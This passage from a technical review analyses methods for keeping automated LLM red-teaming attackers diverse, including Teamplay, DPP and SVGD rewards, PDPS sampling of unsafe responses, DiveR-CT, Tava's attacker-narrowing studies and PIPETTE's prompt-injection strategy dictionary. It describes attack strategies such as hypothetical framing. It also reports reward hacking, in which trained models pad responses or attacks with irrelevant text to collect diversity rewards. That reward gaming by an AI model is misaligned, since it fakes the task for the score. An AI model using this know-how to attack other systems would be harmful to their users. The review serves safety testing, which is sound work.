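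Most of these scores are so close to 100% that they leave almost no room for improvement. GPT-OSS-20B would have been a better test, because the Qwen3 attacker without the bonus succeeded on only 15% to 33% of requests against it, depending on the list. But the comparison of attackers with and without the bonus doesn't include that target.

Park and colleagues also plot diversity against success rate. The bonus increases the diversity of both the Qwen2.5 and the Qwen3 attackers and slightly lowers their success rate, and they recommend it for broader coverage of attack strategies. The plot doesn't establish that coverage is broader, because it shows an average diversity score, which can improve while the strategies stay the same, as happened with the entropy bonus that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. Counting the strategies in the successful conversations, with and without the bonus, would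 show whether it broadens coverage.

### Two attackers that keep apart

*Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025), from Korea University, proposes Teamplay, which trains two attackers side by side. Each earns extra reward based on the KL divergence between them, which encourages them to search different regions. This resembles treating whole policies as SVGD particles, but with only two particles and no gradient sharing. Because Teamplay compares what the attackers write, it doesn't count networks as different if they have different weights but behave identically.

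But KL divergence compares the probabilities of texts, not their meanings. For example, two attackers might differ only in their greeting, with one opening with "hello" 99% of the time and "hi" otherwise, and the other doing the reverse. The divergence between them is about 4.5, which is large compared with a reward of 1 for a successful attack, unless the divergence has a small weight. The two could therefore get most of the extra reward while using the same strategy. The divergence also doesn't spread out either attacker's own attempts, so in the ten-mode example each attacker could settle on one mode.

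The paper's other technique, Defender, stops rewarding prompts that the attacker has already found, so the attacker has to look for new ones. How different the new prompts must be depends on what counts as the same prompt. If only exact repeats lose their reward, changing a word is enough to get it back. Other attackers use softer novelty rewards based on similarity to past attacks.

The paper reports that both techniques made existing reinforcement-learning attackers more effective and more diverse. This is encouraging for Teamplay in particular, because greater success means the divergence reward did not increase diversity just by adding failed attacks. But the added diversity could still come from the kind of rewording that KL divergence rewards.

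### Penalising overused categories

A student project at Stanford University comes closer to measuring coverage because it counts categories. It deserves less weight than the other experiments because it is coursework with one training run per setting.

The students used the grid from Rainbow Teaming, which crosses ten kinds of harm with ten attack styles to make 100 cells. Their attacker and target were both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and they trained the attacker with PPO on three-turn conversations. The attacker received a bonus of α for its first success in each cell. In the repulsive version, it also received a penalty for returning to a cell where more than half of its last eight attempts had succeeded. In the main comparison, the penalty was half the bonus. After 500 training conversations, the students froze the attacker and had it produce 500 more.

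| Bonus α | Success, no penalty | Cells, no penalty | Success, penalty | Cells, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74.8% | 16 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 34.6% | 8 | 94.6% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 67.6% | 25 | 85.6% | 32 |
| 0.7 | 91.6% | 18 | 90.4% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 76.4% | 28 | 71.8% | 8 |

With neither bonus nor penalty, the attacker succeeded 91.4% of the time and reached 24 cells. The best repulsive run reached 32 cells, and its success rate exceeded 70% in 30 of them. The run with the same bonus but no penalty exceeded 70% in 15 cells.

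The results at other settings make it hard to attribute this to repulsion. The penalty raised the number of cells at two values of α and lowered it at three. With α at 0.5, doubling the penalty cut the success rate to 1.6%, a second doubling cut it to 0.2%, and a third brought it back up to 67.6%. The students conclude that repulsion works when the penalty is between 0.15 and 0.25, but the ends of that range are just the penalties used in the two successful runs. Swings this large may simply result from training an attacker with PPO for only 500 conversations, and repeated runs at each setting would show whether they do.

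The count also depends on when it is made. During training, the run with the penalty reached fewer cells than its counterpart without it at every value of α. The best repulsive run succeeded in 35 cells, compared with 39 for its counterpart. In the two favourable settings, the penalty reduced the number of cells the attacker lost by the end. A developer who saves every successful attack as it appears would have done better without the penalty, and only one who wants a finished attacker to reuse would have gained from it.

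### Comparisons that would separate repulsion from its side effects

Removing the DPP, as Zhang and Wan did, changes both how similar the surviving prompts are and how many of the top-scoring candidates survive. The second change could affect the results by itself, because searches often benefit from keeping some weaker candidates, however they are chosen. A fair control would keep five prompts at random from the best 20 or so, and another would run five independent searches. If either did as well as the DPP, the benefit could not be attributed to the determinant.

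A bonus in the reward needs a similar control. The bonus adds variation to rewards that would otherwise be equal, and GRPO magnifies that variation, as in the example with nine copies. A random bonus of the same size, given above the same threshold, would show how much of any change comes from the added noise.

CoFiBreak counts strategies, but it compares an attacker that has two diversity rewards, one for repulsion between embeddings and one for neglected strategies, with an attacker that has neither. The count therefore doesn't show how much each reward contributed. The missing experiment would switch only the repulsion on and off, give both attackers the same number of queries, and sort their successes by strategy or, better, by which fix to the target stops them.

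Such an experiment should include a simpler method for comparison. Besides a reward that compares strategies, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest telling the attacker which strategy to use on each attempt. This method needs no kernel and guarantees that the attacker at least tries every strategy on the list, but it can't produce a strategy that nobody has thought of.

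## Evidence from driving tests, model training and response sampling

Tasks outside red teaming can supply some of the comparisons that red teaming lacks. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and an ambiguous question can have a full list of valid readings, so researchers can check whether repulsion found more correct answers or valid readings. But each of these tasks also gives the sampler something that red-teaming prompts don't, such as continuous inputs or an exact record of behaviour.

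### SVGD and dangerous traffic

The system most similar to an SVGD attacker is PToP, which tests self-driving software in the CARLA simulator. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used SVGD to choose where the other road users start. A second program then steers them during the simulation to make the self-driving car fail. A failure could be a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light, or standing still for more than 15 seconds when the route is clear.

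Each scenario has 20 road users, and the five that look most dangerous become particles. A particle consists of three numbers, which give the road user's distance ahead of the car, its distance to the side, and its heading relative to the car.

SVGD needs a gradient, which the simulator doesn't supply. After each run, PToP therefore scores how dangerous each encounter was and trains a small neural network to predict that score from the starting position. The network then supplies the gradient. The score uses the five frames around the closest approach:

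hazard = 1 − ∏ (1 − distance cue)(1 − heading cue)(1 − speed cue)

Each cue lies between 0 and 1, and the product runs over the five frames. Even cues of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 in every frame give a hazard of 0.89. The heading cue is 1 for a vehicle facing the opposite way, so the formula as printed gives such a vehicle the maximum hazard at any distance.

The particles' target distribution is proportional to exp(τ × predicted hazard). The kernel is exp(−d²/w), where d is a weighted distance between two particles and w is the median squared distance. The main experiments set τ to 1, which makes the most dangerous starting position at most 2.7 times as probable as the safest. With τ at 5, the ratio can reach 148, and the particles collapsed into one mode. SVGD therefore kept its particles apart only when the target distribution was nearly flat.

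Liang and colleagues compared PToP with three other testers on four maps, using each to test Apollo, an open-source driving system. Each tester ran 400 simulations per map, which took six hours, and the researchers repeated this four times. Of the other three testers, MOSAT evolves starting positions and fixed manoeuvres with a genetic algorithm, GARL combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning, and KING starts from random positions and then steers with the same gradient method as PToP.

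The headline gains of up to 27.68% in safety violations, 9.6% in scenario diversity and 16.78% in map coverage are relative, and each comes from one comparison on one map. The share of simulations with a violation rose by five percentage points, from 18.06% to 23.06%. Diversity, the average distance between the starting states of failing scenarios, rose from 0.302 to 0.331. Map coverage, the share of possible starting points that road users near the car occupied in failing scenarios, rose from 54.41% to 63.54%. The results include larger gains in diversity and map coverage. For example, PToP's map coverage was 43% higher than MOSAT's on the rural map. The statistics need some caution because one reported 95% interval does not contain the difference it describes. PToP's average coverage on the rural map was 23 points above GARL's, but the interval runs from 8 to 13 points.

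Liang and colleagues also replaced parts of PToP, which allows a more useful comparison. The table averages the results over the four maps.

| How the tester chose starting positions | Violation rate | Diversity | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (KING) | 19.9% | 0.294 | 43.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 20.2% | 0.292 | 39.2% |
| At random, then SVGD | 19.7% | 0.296 | 46.5% |
| Adaptive random testing, then SVGD (PToP) | 22.8% | 0.321 | 48.7% |

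Adding SVGD to random starts raised map coverage by 3.5 points but left the violation rate and diversity almost unchanged. Both rose only with adaptive random testing, an older method that generates random candidates and picks the one farthest from its nearest earlier scenario. No run used adaptive random testing without SVGD, so adaptive random testing may account for most of the gain.

This is probably because each particle is one road user. The repulsion spreads cyclists and cars around a single scene but doesn't push scenarios away from each other. The equivalent in red teaming would be making the parts of one attack differ from each other without making the next attack different. The two measures of variety also describe positions rather than causes, so a hundred crashes with the same cause on different streets would score well.

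Little of the SVGD step carries over to prompts. Moving a cyclist by a metre gives another valid scenario, but a prompt can't be changed in such small steps. Repulsion is also much weaker in the hundreds of dimensions of a text embedding than in three dimensions.

Adaptive random testing would be easier to transfer because it needs only distances between inputs. An attacker could write many candidate prompts and send the one farthest from its nearest earlier prompt, provided that the embedding separates failure modes. The learned hazard score also has a counterpart in the statistical model that Lee and colleagues used in 2023 to predict which messages would make a chatbot fail.

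### Determinants in the training reward

Language models are closer to attackers than driving scenarios are, and two studies have trained them with a determinant in the reward. Chen and colleagues trained models this way to follow instructions, summarise news, write short stories and solve school mathematics problems. In the main experiments, the model wrote four responses to each prompt and received their ordinary rewards plus α · log det(L + I), where L contains the dot products of the responses' embeddings. Each response received credit for the amount it added to the log-determinant, and Park and colleagues later used the same rule for attackers.

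Chen and colleagues show that if α equals the weight of the KL penalty and the identity matrix is left out, the ideal result of training is a DPP over groups of responses. A model that writes each response independently can't reach this ideal.

The table compares three training methods on two of the tasks. A reward model scored the instruction responses. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique among ten answers to a mathematics problem.

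| Reward | Instructions, one response | Instructions, best of ten | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, best of ten | Unique four-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 5.65 | 8.39 | 76.8% | 87.9% | 32% |
| Quality and token entropy | 4.71 | 7.70 | 77.0% | 92.6% | 38% |
| Quality and determinant | 5.92 | 8.74 | 76.3% | 91.2% | 42% |

The determinant improved the best of ten responses on both tasks and lowered accuracy on single mathematics answers by half a point. This is encouraging for red teaming, where an attacker also gets many attempts. But more varied wording didn't reliably lead to more successful attempts. The entropy bonus produced a correct mathematics answer slightly more often than the determinant did, with less measured variety. Another method, which favours correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, made 86% of four-word runs unique but produced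 a correct answer for only 80.4% of the problems.

With two responses per prompt instead of four, the best-of-ten score for instructions fell to 8.13, below the score from training on quality alone. Raising α to 1.5 or 2 increased variety but lowered the score for single responses to about 5.4.

In the finding most relevant to red teaming, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made the embeddings of its responses differ. This happened when the reward for quality depended only on a correct final answer, so Chen and colleagues switched to a reward model that scores the whole response. An attacker with a yes-or-no judge could also add unrelated sentences to an attack that already works. Giving the bonus only to successful attacks wouldn't prevent this, because the padded attacks still succeed.

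Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid text embeddings in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*. Their models act as agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The developer chooses which features of behaviour should vary, such as the types of action an agent takes or the places it visits. Each attempt is described by a short list of numbers that don't change when the text is padded.

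An attempt i then earns credit equal to

det(K + ηI) / det(K₋ᵢ + ηI)

where K is the kernel matrix for the group, K₋ᵢ is the same matrix without attempt i, and η is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. When η is close to zero, this is the squared distance dᵢ² by which a greedy DPP ranks candidates. Fu and colleagues standardise the credits within each group before adding them to the advantages.

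The baseline in ALFWorld was GiGPO, a version of GRPO that also gives credit to individual steps. The GiGPO agent succeeded in 91.6% of attempts. Using the determinant to reward varied actions left that rate unchanged and roughly doubled the diversity of actions among successful attempts. Using it to reward varied locations tripled the diversity score but lowered success to 87.8%. Fu and colleagues also tried average distance in place of the determinant, which gave a lower success rate for actions (86.8%) but a higher one for locations (90.5%).

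They then tested whether the variety was useful. On tasks with known alternative solutions, they either told the agent to avoid certain locations or removed access to locations the task relied on. The agent had been trained with average distance, not the determinant, and received no further training for this test.

| Condition | GiGPO | With a reward for varied locations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 99.2% | 97.5% |
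| Forbidden locations | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Unavailable locations | 77.9% | 85.4% |

This test would suit red teaming well. A developer could fix the weakness that an attacker exploits most, then measure how often the attacker still succeeds without being retrained. The attacker would fail if it had learned only one trick, but would still find some of the remaining failure modes if it had learned several. In one ALFWorld task, the GiGPO agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the agent with the extra reward used three routes.

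The features are harder to carry over to red teaming. ALFWorld records every place an agent visits, but a judge has to infer an attack's strategy from its text, as in CoFiBreak's reward for neglected strategies. The attacker can then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing varied texts when the answers are known

Neither training study kept the pool of candidates fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of finding varied texts from the effect of choosing among them. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* gives several selection methods the same pool, written by a language model. Either a k-DPP draws a set from the pool at random or a greedy algorithm picks a set.

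The quality of a text is based on the probability p that the language model assigns to it. Each text contributes a factor of p^(1/T) to the determinant, where T is the temperature. The temperature is essential for long texts. If the log-probabilities of two texts differ by 20, then at T = 1 one factor is almost 500 million times the other, so differences in similarity hardly matter. At T = 50, the ratio is only 1.5.

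In the first experiment, the language model generated 400 candidate continuations for each of 50 web texts, and each method chose ten per text. K-means, the comparison method, sorts the candidates' embeddings into ten clusters and takes the most probable text from each. At about the same average log-probability, greedy selection reached a log-determinant, a measure of diversity, of −2.4, compared with −4.7 for K-means and −8.5 for independent samples. Greedy selection maximises this determinant, but its choices were also the most diverse when measured with another embedder and by shared words.

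Random draws from the DPP did worse than K-means at intermediate levels of diversity. But 20–60% of the texts change between draws from the same pool, which would be useful to a developer who tests repeatedly.

Two further experiments used tasks with known answers. In Ambrosia, a collection of database questions that each have two or three valid readings, every method chose three queries. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, every method chose ten solutions. The table gives each method's results at the setting that scored best on the first measure for each task.

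| Selection | Ambrosia: readings covered | Ambrosia: valid queries | GSM8K: at least one correct | GSM8K: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 23.3% | 39.4% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| K-means | 24.0% | 36.4% | 90.5% | 56.0% |
| Random DPP draw | 24.4% | 37.5% | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Greedy DPP | 25.1% | 32.2% | 91.5% | 50.2% |

Ambrosia is the closest of these tasks to measuring coverage, because people have listed the readings and a program can check each query by running it. The DPP beat independent samples by only one or two percentage points, and its lead over K-means was too small to establish across questions. The pool limited coverage much more, since even the best pools contained only 42% of the valid readings on average. This is a further reason to apply repulsion during the search for attacks rather than afterwards.

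On GSM8K, the DPP increased diversity without solving more problems. The researchers compared pairs of solutions within each set and found that the share with different final answers was 12% for independent samples and 31% for greedy selection. The share that reached the same answer by different methods was about 10% in both cases. Much of the added variety therefore came from wrong answers, which are comparable to failed attacks in red teaming.

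The DPP helped more on harder problems. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a collection of competition questions, greedy DPP selection found at least one correct solution for 77.7%, compared with 73.5% for independent samples. Nearly all of this gain came from the three hardest of the five levels. K-means reached 76.3%, again too close to the DPP's result to tell the two methods apart. An attacker might likewise gain more from repulsion on a well-defended target than on one that fails almost every time it is attacked.

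The kernel explains much of the weak result on GSM8K. The researchers edited solutions in two ways, changing either the final answer or only the connecting words and formatting. Changing the answer moved the embedding further than changing the wording and formatting in just 5% of comparisons. Prompting the embedder to represent the answer and the arithmetic raised this to 15%, but the DPP still solved no more problems than independent sampling.

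They then added each solution's final answer to its embedding, so the DPP's kernel reflected which solutions disagreed but not which were correct. Greedy selection now included a correct solution for 97.5% of the problems, close to the 98.7% for which the pool contained one. The determinant therefore worked well once the kernel captured the relevant distinction. In red teaming, that distinction is the failure mode, which no program can extract from an attack the way it can extract a final answer from a solution.

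The temperature is also hard to choose, because the best value differed between tasks and finding it required known answers or a desired level of diversity. In red teaming, a developer has no list of failure modes to tune the temperature against. A poor choice can also make random draws unreliable. On the web texts and GSM8K, at most of the temperatures other than 1, a few texts carried so much weight that for most prompts the pool was equivalent to fewer than ten equally weighted candidates.

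### Different responses to one prompt

All the methods so far vary the input or the answer to a harmless task. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, keep a harmful request fixed and vary the target's responses. Safety training often makes an unsafe response rare without making it impossible. If its probability is ρ, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent responses is

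1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

With ρ at 1%, this probability is 15% for 16 responses and 47% for 64. Most of those responses are near-identical refusals, so Hajra and colleagues try to avoid finishing them. Their method PDPS starts 1,024 responses and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256, extends those by another 64 tokens, and finishes 64 of them. A variant makes one more cut and finishes only 16.

At each cut, PDPS looks for a set that maximises the average probability per token plus λ times the average distance between embeddings. The repulsion therefore comes from average distance rather than a determinant. Average distance tends to favour tight clusters, but this does little harm here because unsafe responses usually lie far from refusals, and a method needs only one unsafe response to count as successful.

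Hajra and colleagues tested four open models, from Llama 2 (2023) to Qwen3 14B (2025), on 100 requests from each of four collections. The table shows the average share of requests that drew at least one unsafe response. Diverse beam search is an older method that penalises parallel responses for choosing the same tokens.

| Finished responses | Independent sampling | Diverse beam search | PDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
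| 16 | 45% | 43% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 61% | 96% |

Finishing only 64 responses with PDPS gave results close to those from finishing all 1,024, in 8–29% of the time. But the table overstates the efficiency of PDPS because it counts only finished responses. With a maximum length of 512 tokens, the version that finishes 64 responses can generate about 106,000 tokens, enough for 208 full-length responses. Independent sampling with 208 responses would have been a fairer comparison and would have shown how much of the gain comes from repulsion.

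The unsafe responses PDPS found were also more useful for training. When Hajra and colleagues used them as negative examples, the share of requests that drew an unsafe response in 64 attempts fell from 75% to 24%. Examples from independent sampling reduced it to 36%, and those from diverse beam search to 41%. Hajra and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, but PDPS usually found more unsafe responses than independent sampling, so the amount of training data may have contributed.

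These results concern the target's rare outputs rather than the attacks that might cause them. Two unsafe answers can differ completely in content and still come from the same failure to refuse one request, so varied responses don't imply that the method found more failure modes. A method that never changes the request also can't discover new ways of asking. The experiments do show that an attack can appear to fail because the tester sampled only one response.

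A further test shows that the advantage of PDPS depends on the prompt. On Qwen3 32B, 64 PDPS responses exposed a failure for 43% of the requests in one collection, compared with 15% for 64 independent responses. When Hajra and colleagues added a short, known attack phrase to every request, the figures rose to 100% and 99%. The phrase made unsafe responses so common that repulsion among responses was hardly necessary.

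PDPS compares responses using the target's internal states, which a developer can access but most outsiders can't. An attacker model could apply the same gradual pruning to its own attacks without that access. It could begin a thousand attacks, discard those that start alike, and finish only the rest before sending any to the target. This would work only if an attack's opening revealed its strategy. Refusals are easy to recognise from their first words, but two attacks can open with the same harmless story and later exploit different weaknesses.

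## Training records of attackers that use reinforcement learning

Training an attacker by reinforcement learning can leave a record of the attacks it wrote at each stage. Researchers can use this record to tell when the attacks started to look alike and whether a reward for variety slowed the convergence. Most such rewards are a form of repulsion. Apart from the determinant bonuses described earlier, they use simpler formulas than a DPP or SVGD.

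### Early rewards for novelty

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, used PPO to train an attacker that made GPT-2-xl, a 2019 model, write toxic text. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the reply was toxic with the average cosine distance between prompts in the same training batch. Prompts from two attackers trained this way drew toxic replies 31% of the time on average, while less than 1% of the text that GPT-2-xl wrote unprompted was toxic. Without the distance term, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the replies was toxic.

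This collapse is odd because attackers normally settle on something that works, like the "invisible" questions of 2022. One classifier supplied the reward and a different one counted the toxic replies, so the attacker may have settled on text that fooled only the reward classifier. The distance term prevented the collapse, but the attackers still covered a narrow range of topics. The ten prompts that Casper and colleagues print all concern men, women, homosexuality or the police.

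A batch contains only current attacks, so an attacker can drop one narrow habit for another and later return to it without losing any reward. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares each attack with earlier ones instead. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, write its novelty reward as

novelty(a) = −Σ φ(a) · φ(a′)

where φ(a) is the embedding of attack a, and the sum runs over attacks a′ drawn from everything the attacker has written during training. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also reward attacks for differing from past ones.

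Curiosity-driven red teaming adds novelty to the judge's score, so a more toxic reply can make up for a less novel attack. DiveR-CT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, sets a required level τ for the judge's score and lets the attacker pursue novelty once it reaches that level:

maximise E[novelty] subject to E[score] ≥ τ

During training, a weight on the score (a Lagrange multiplier) grows while the attacker's score is below τ and shrinks while it is above τ. In the ten-mode example, every mix of modes scores at least 0.80 on average, so with τ at 0.80, an attacker could spread over all ten modes and still meet τ.

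### Why novelty against a long history stagnates

Comparing attacks with the whole history works less and less well as the history grows. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks of one kind and then finds another kind. Two attacks of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. The first attack of the new kind has an average similarity to the history of 0.1. After 100 more like it, the average for the next one is still only

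(10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.9) / 10,100 ≈ 0.108

so the attacker can go on repeating its discovery for almost the full novelty reward. If the history had started with 100 attacks instead of 10,000, the average would have risen to 0.5.

An attacker can also collapse onto a single optimum of the novelty reward itself. An attack's average similarity to the history equals the dot product of its embedding with the history's average embedding, which hardly changes once the history is long. The attack whose embedding points farthest from this average therefore keeps earning the highest novelty reward.

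DiveR-CT avoids most of this by comparing an attack only with its nearest neighbours in the history. In the example, the ten nearest neighbours of the next attack would all be of the new kind, so its similarity would be 0.9 and the attacker would no longer gain by repeating it.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a growing history also distorts reported results. If researchers use the novelty scores recorded during training, they compare early attacks with a short history and late attacks with a long one. *RedRFT*, released in June 2025, recomputes every score against the complete history after training and discards gibberish. It scores an attack's diversity as −ln ρ(a), where ρ(a) estimates how densely the attacker's other attacks surround it.

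*RedRFT* runs five methods on the same PPO code, because small differences in implementation can change the outcome of PPO training. They are plain reinforcement learning, a version of Casper and colleagues' reward, curiosity-driven red teaming, DiveR-CT and CALM. CALM pays the attacker after every token, with a reward of

1 / (ρ(s) d(s))

where s is the text so far, ρ(s) is how common that text is in the history, and d(s) is how common it is in the current attacker's output. DiveR-CT did better than curiosity-driven red teaming, while rewards for each token did about as well as rewards for whole prompts. Large batches made training more stable, and the KL penalty proved essential.

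DiveR-CT's advantage is consistent with the argument about stagnation, but it could equally come from treating the judge's score as a requirement. The tests also limited attacks to ten tokens, which leaves little room for different strategies. The overall score sums the product of toxicity and diversity, so, like RedTopic's measure, it can rise just because more attacks succeed.

### How attack spread fell while success rose

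Two studies from November 2026 follow attackers that were not rewarded for variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. After every second update, the target was trained on some of the attacks that had succeeded against it.

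Spread is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, so an attacker can't raise it by covering more topics. Tava measured it on 26 requests kept out of training and divided it by its value before training. The table gives the results after 24 updates. The success rates are for the first attack on each request, against the original, untrained target.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
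|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, as a share of its starting value | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, for attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of successes that used hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Part of the fall is due to length. Attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, and longer attacks are closer together in embedding space even before training. The row for attacks of similar length reduces this effect. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 also became more common, rising from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

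Hypothetical framing presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment. An automatic labeller found it in none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes and in 63% of the successes from the last three updates, pooled over the runs. But in Run 3, four strategies each accounted for between 17% and 32% of the successes at the end, although the spread of the attacks had fallen as far as in the other runs. The attacks had become more alike within each strategy, which a count of strategies alone would not have shown.

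The spread fell unevenly, rising to 1.41 times its starting value after the first update in Run 1 and to 1.66 times after the second update in Run 2. Work on reasoning models by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), which Tava cites in the second study, may explain why. They tie the change in a model's entropy to the covariance between an output's probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when outputs that are already likely receive above-average rewards, and it can rise when rare outputs receive them.

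At the start, the attacker's usual attacks nearly always failed. Over the first three updates, hypothetical framing made up only 7–8% of attacks but 10–18% of successes. Training therefore made a rare kind of attack more common, which would tend to widen the spread. By the last three updates, hypothetical framing made up 41–74% of attacks, so rewarding it further would narrow the spread. The gap between its share of attacks and its share of successes was smallest in Run 3, where the spread barely rose at first. With only three runs, this could be a coincidence.

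A developer who stopped training early might therefore keep the variety but would give up much of the success. After eight updates, Run 1 still had slightly more than its original spread, but its success rate was 42%, half of what it finally reached. The size of the final fall in spread is somewhat uncertain because Tava ended training earlier than planned, partly for budget reasons and after the spread had clearly dropped in all three runs. With more training, the spread could have recovered somewhat, as it did in Run 1, where it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

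### Six possible causes of the narrowing

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava used three new runs to look for the cause of the reduced attacker diversity. One repeated the earlier design, one kept the target frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Target also trains | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
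| Success rate after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |
| Attacks with the most common first four words, updates 21–24 | 83–88% | 80–92% | 62–77% |

The study considers six explanations for the narrowing. One is that the target learns to resist most attacks, leaving the attacker with only a few that work. Results with a frozen target contradict this, since the attacker narrowed about six updates sooner than it did against a trained target and ended with about the same spread. However, each round of target training lasted only about 12 optimiser steps, so a target that learns faster might have a different effect.

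The attacker learns from at most 512 randomly chosen attacks per update, and these were no less varied than the rest, so the sampling does not explain the fall in spread. Occasional very large updates cannot fully explain it either, because the spread fell by almost 30% in the half-rate run, where every update was small. That run kept more variety partly because it made slower progress. Among checkpoints with success rates between 40% and 50%, its average spread was 0.75, compared with 0.93 when the target also trained and 0.68 with the frozen target.

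The fall could also be an artefact of the measure. Adjusting for length raised the final spread by 0.05 to 0.14, which leaves most of the fall in two runs and about half in the half-rate run. Two attacks on the same request share few three-word sequences even when their openings and strategies match, so a measure based on those sequences stayed within 4% of its early value throughout, and a developer who tracked only wording would have missed the narrowing.

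That leaves two explanations, which can both be true. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and a reward for success alone makes those attacks more common. In all three runs, including the one with a frozen target, an attack over updates 2 to 12 was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match from the previous round had succeeded. Successful attacks were also more alike than the full set of valid attacks in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs.

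The most common attacks were only slightly better than the ones they replaced. Late in training, in the runs with the normal learning rate, attacks with the most common opening succeeded about 60% of the time, and those with other openings succeeded about 50% of the time. GRPO then made the other openings even rarer. Once nearly every attack in a group shares an opening, the group's average is close to that opening's success rate, so attacks that use it have an average advantage near zero. The few attacks with other openings succeed less often, so their average advantage is negative.

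Tava never changed the reward, so these records can't prove that the reward caused the narrowing. In the three earlier runs, a strategy's extra share of the successes hardly predicted whether it became more common at the next update. Each condition was run only once, and two of the runs differed in spread by 0.16 after two updates, while their settings were still identical. The frozen target's faster narrowing may therefore be partly due to chance. The general fall in spread is better supported because it appeared in all six runs.

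### A diversity reward that helped once and failed once

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues changed the reward for an attacker based on Qwen3-8B. The attacker takes any goal written in plain language. Each of its 36,220 training instructions names a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request. This resembles Bullwinkel and colleagues' suggestion to tell the attacker which strategy to use.

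Training with GRPO and no diversity reward raised the best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on goals it had trained on, and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, despite the detailed instructions.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks with low average similarity to a fixed set that the untrained model had written beforehand. With Qwen3-8B as the target and one pass through the training data, the added reward slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on new ones. The successful attacks also became more varied than the untrained model's. With Gemma 3 12B as the target and three passes, the attacker collapsed and almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals.

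They don't know why, and each result comes from a single run. The balance between the rewards may have contributed. A success earned 0.2 in both runs and the two rewards had equal weight, so lowering the average similarity by 0.2 was worth as much as making the target fail. An attacker could earn a high reward by writing text unlike the reference attacks, whether it worked or not. But the successful run had the same balance, so this can't be the whole explanation.

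A fixed set avoids the stagnation of a growing history, but the attacker can still earn the reward by repeating one new attack. The reward is for moving away from the untrained model's attacks, and the formula does not compare the new attacks with each other.

### Rewarding new strategies instead of new wording

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied what happens when developers train a target on the prompt injection attacks they find. In November 2026 the researchers compared two existing attackers designed to preserve variety in different ways. RL-Hammer can reward low word overlap or embedding distance. PISmith has an entropy bonus that shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough, which removes much of the pressure to explore as soon as one strategy works.

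Neither approach directly rewards new strategies. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their attacker earned its diversity rewards by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text before the same attack. Chen and colleagues saw the same kind of padding when they trained models with a determinant.

To estimate coverage, He and colleagues collected the strategies in each attacker's successful attacks so far and scored, from 0 to 1, how well they explained attacks from ChatInject, a collection that no attacker had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down after the first two of nine checks. Both were still finding successful attacks, but the strategies in these explained little more of ChatInject.

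*PIPETTE* rewards the attacker for strategies missing from a dictionary, which it builds as follows.

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how the text redirects the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An attack can get several explanations if it combines strategies.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix X.
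3. An algorithm looks for a small set of vectors D that can rebuild all the explanations, by minimising

½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |Γₖⱼ|

Each column of D stands for one strategy, and Γₖⱼ is the amount of strategy k in explanation j. The second term keeps most of these amounts at zero, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. A language model then writes a description of every strategy, and the system merges near-duplicates.

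For a new attack, the system finds the dictionary entries that best rebuild its explanation, and a language model grades from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack. Rescaling the grade gives a score E between 0 and 1, and the attacker earns

success × (1 − E)

on top of its ordinary reward for success. A successful attack that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra. One with a grade of 2 has an E of 0.25 and earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however new it is.

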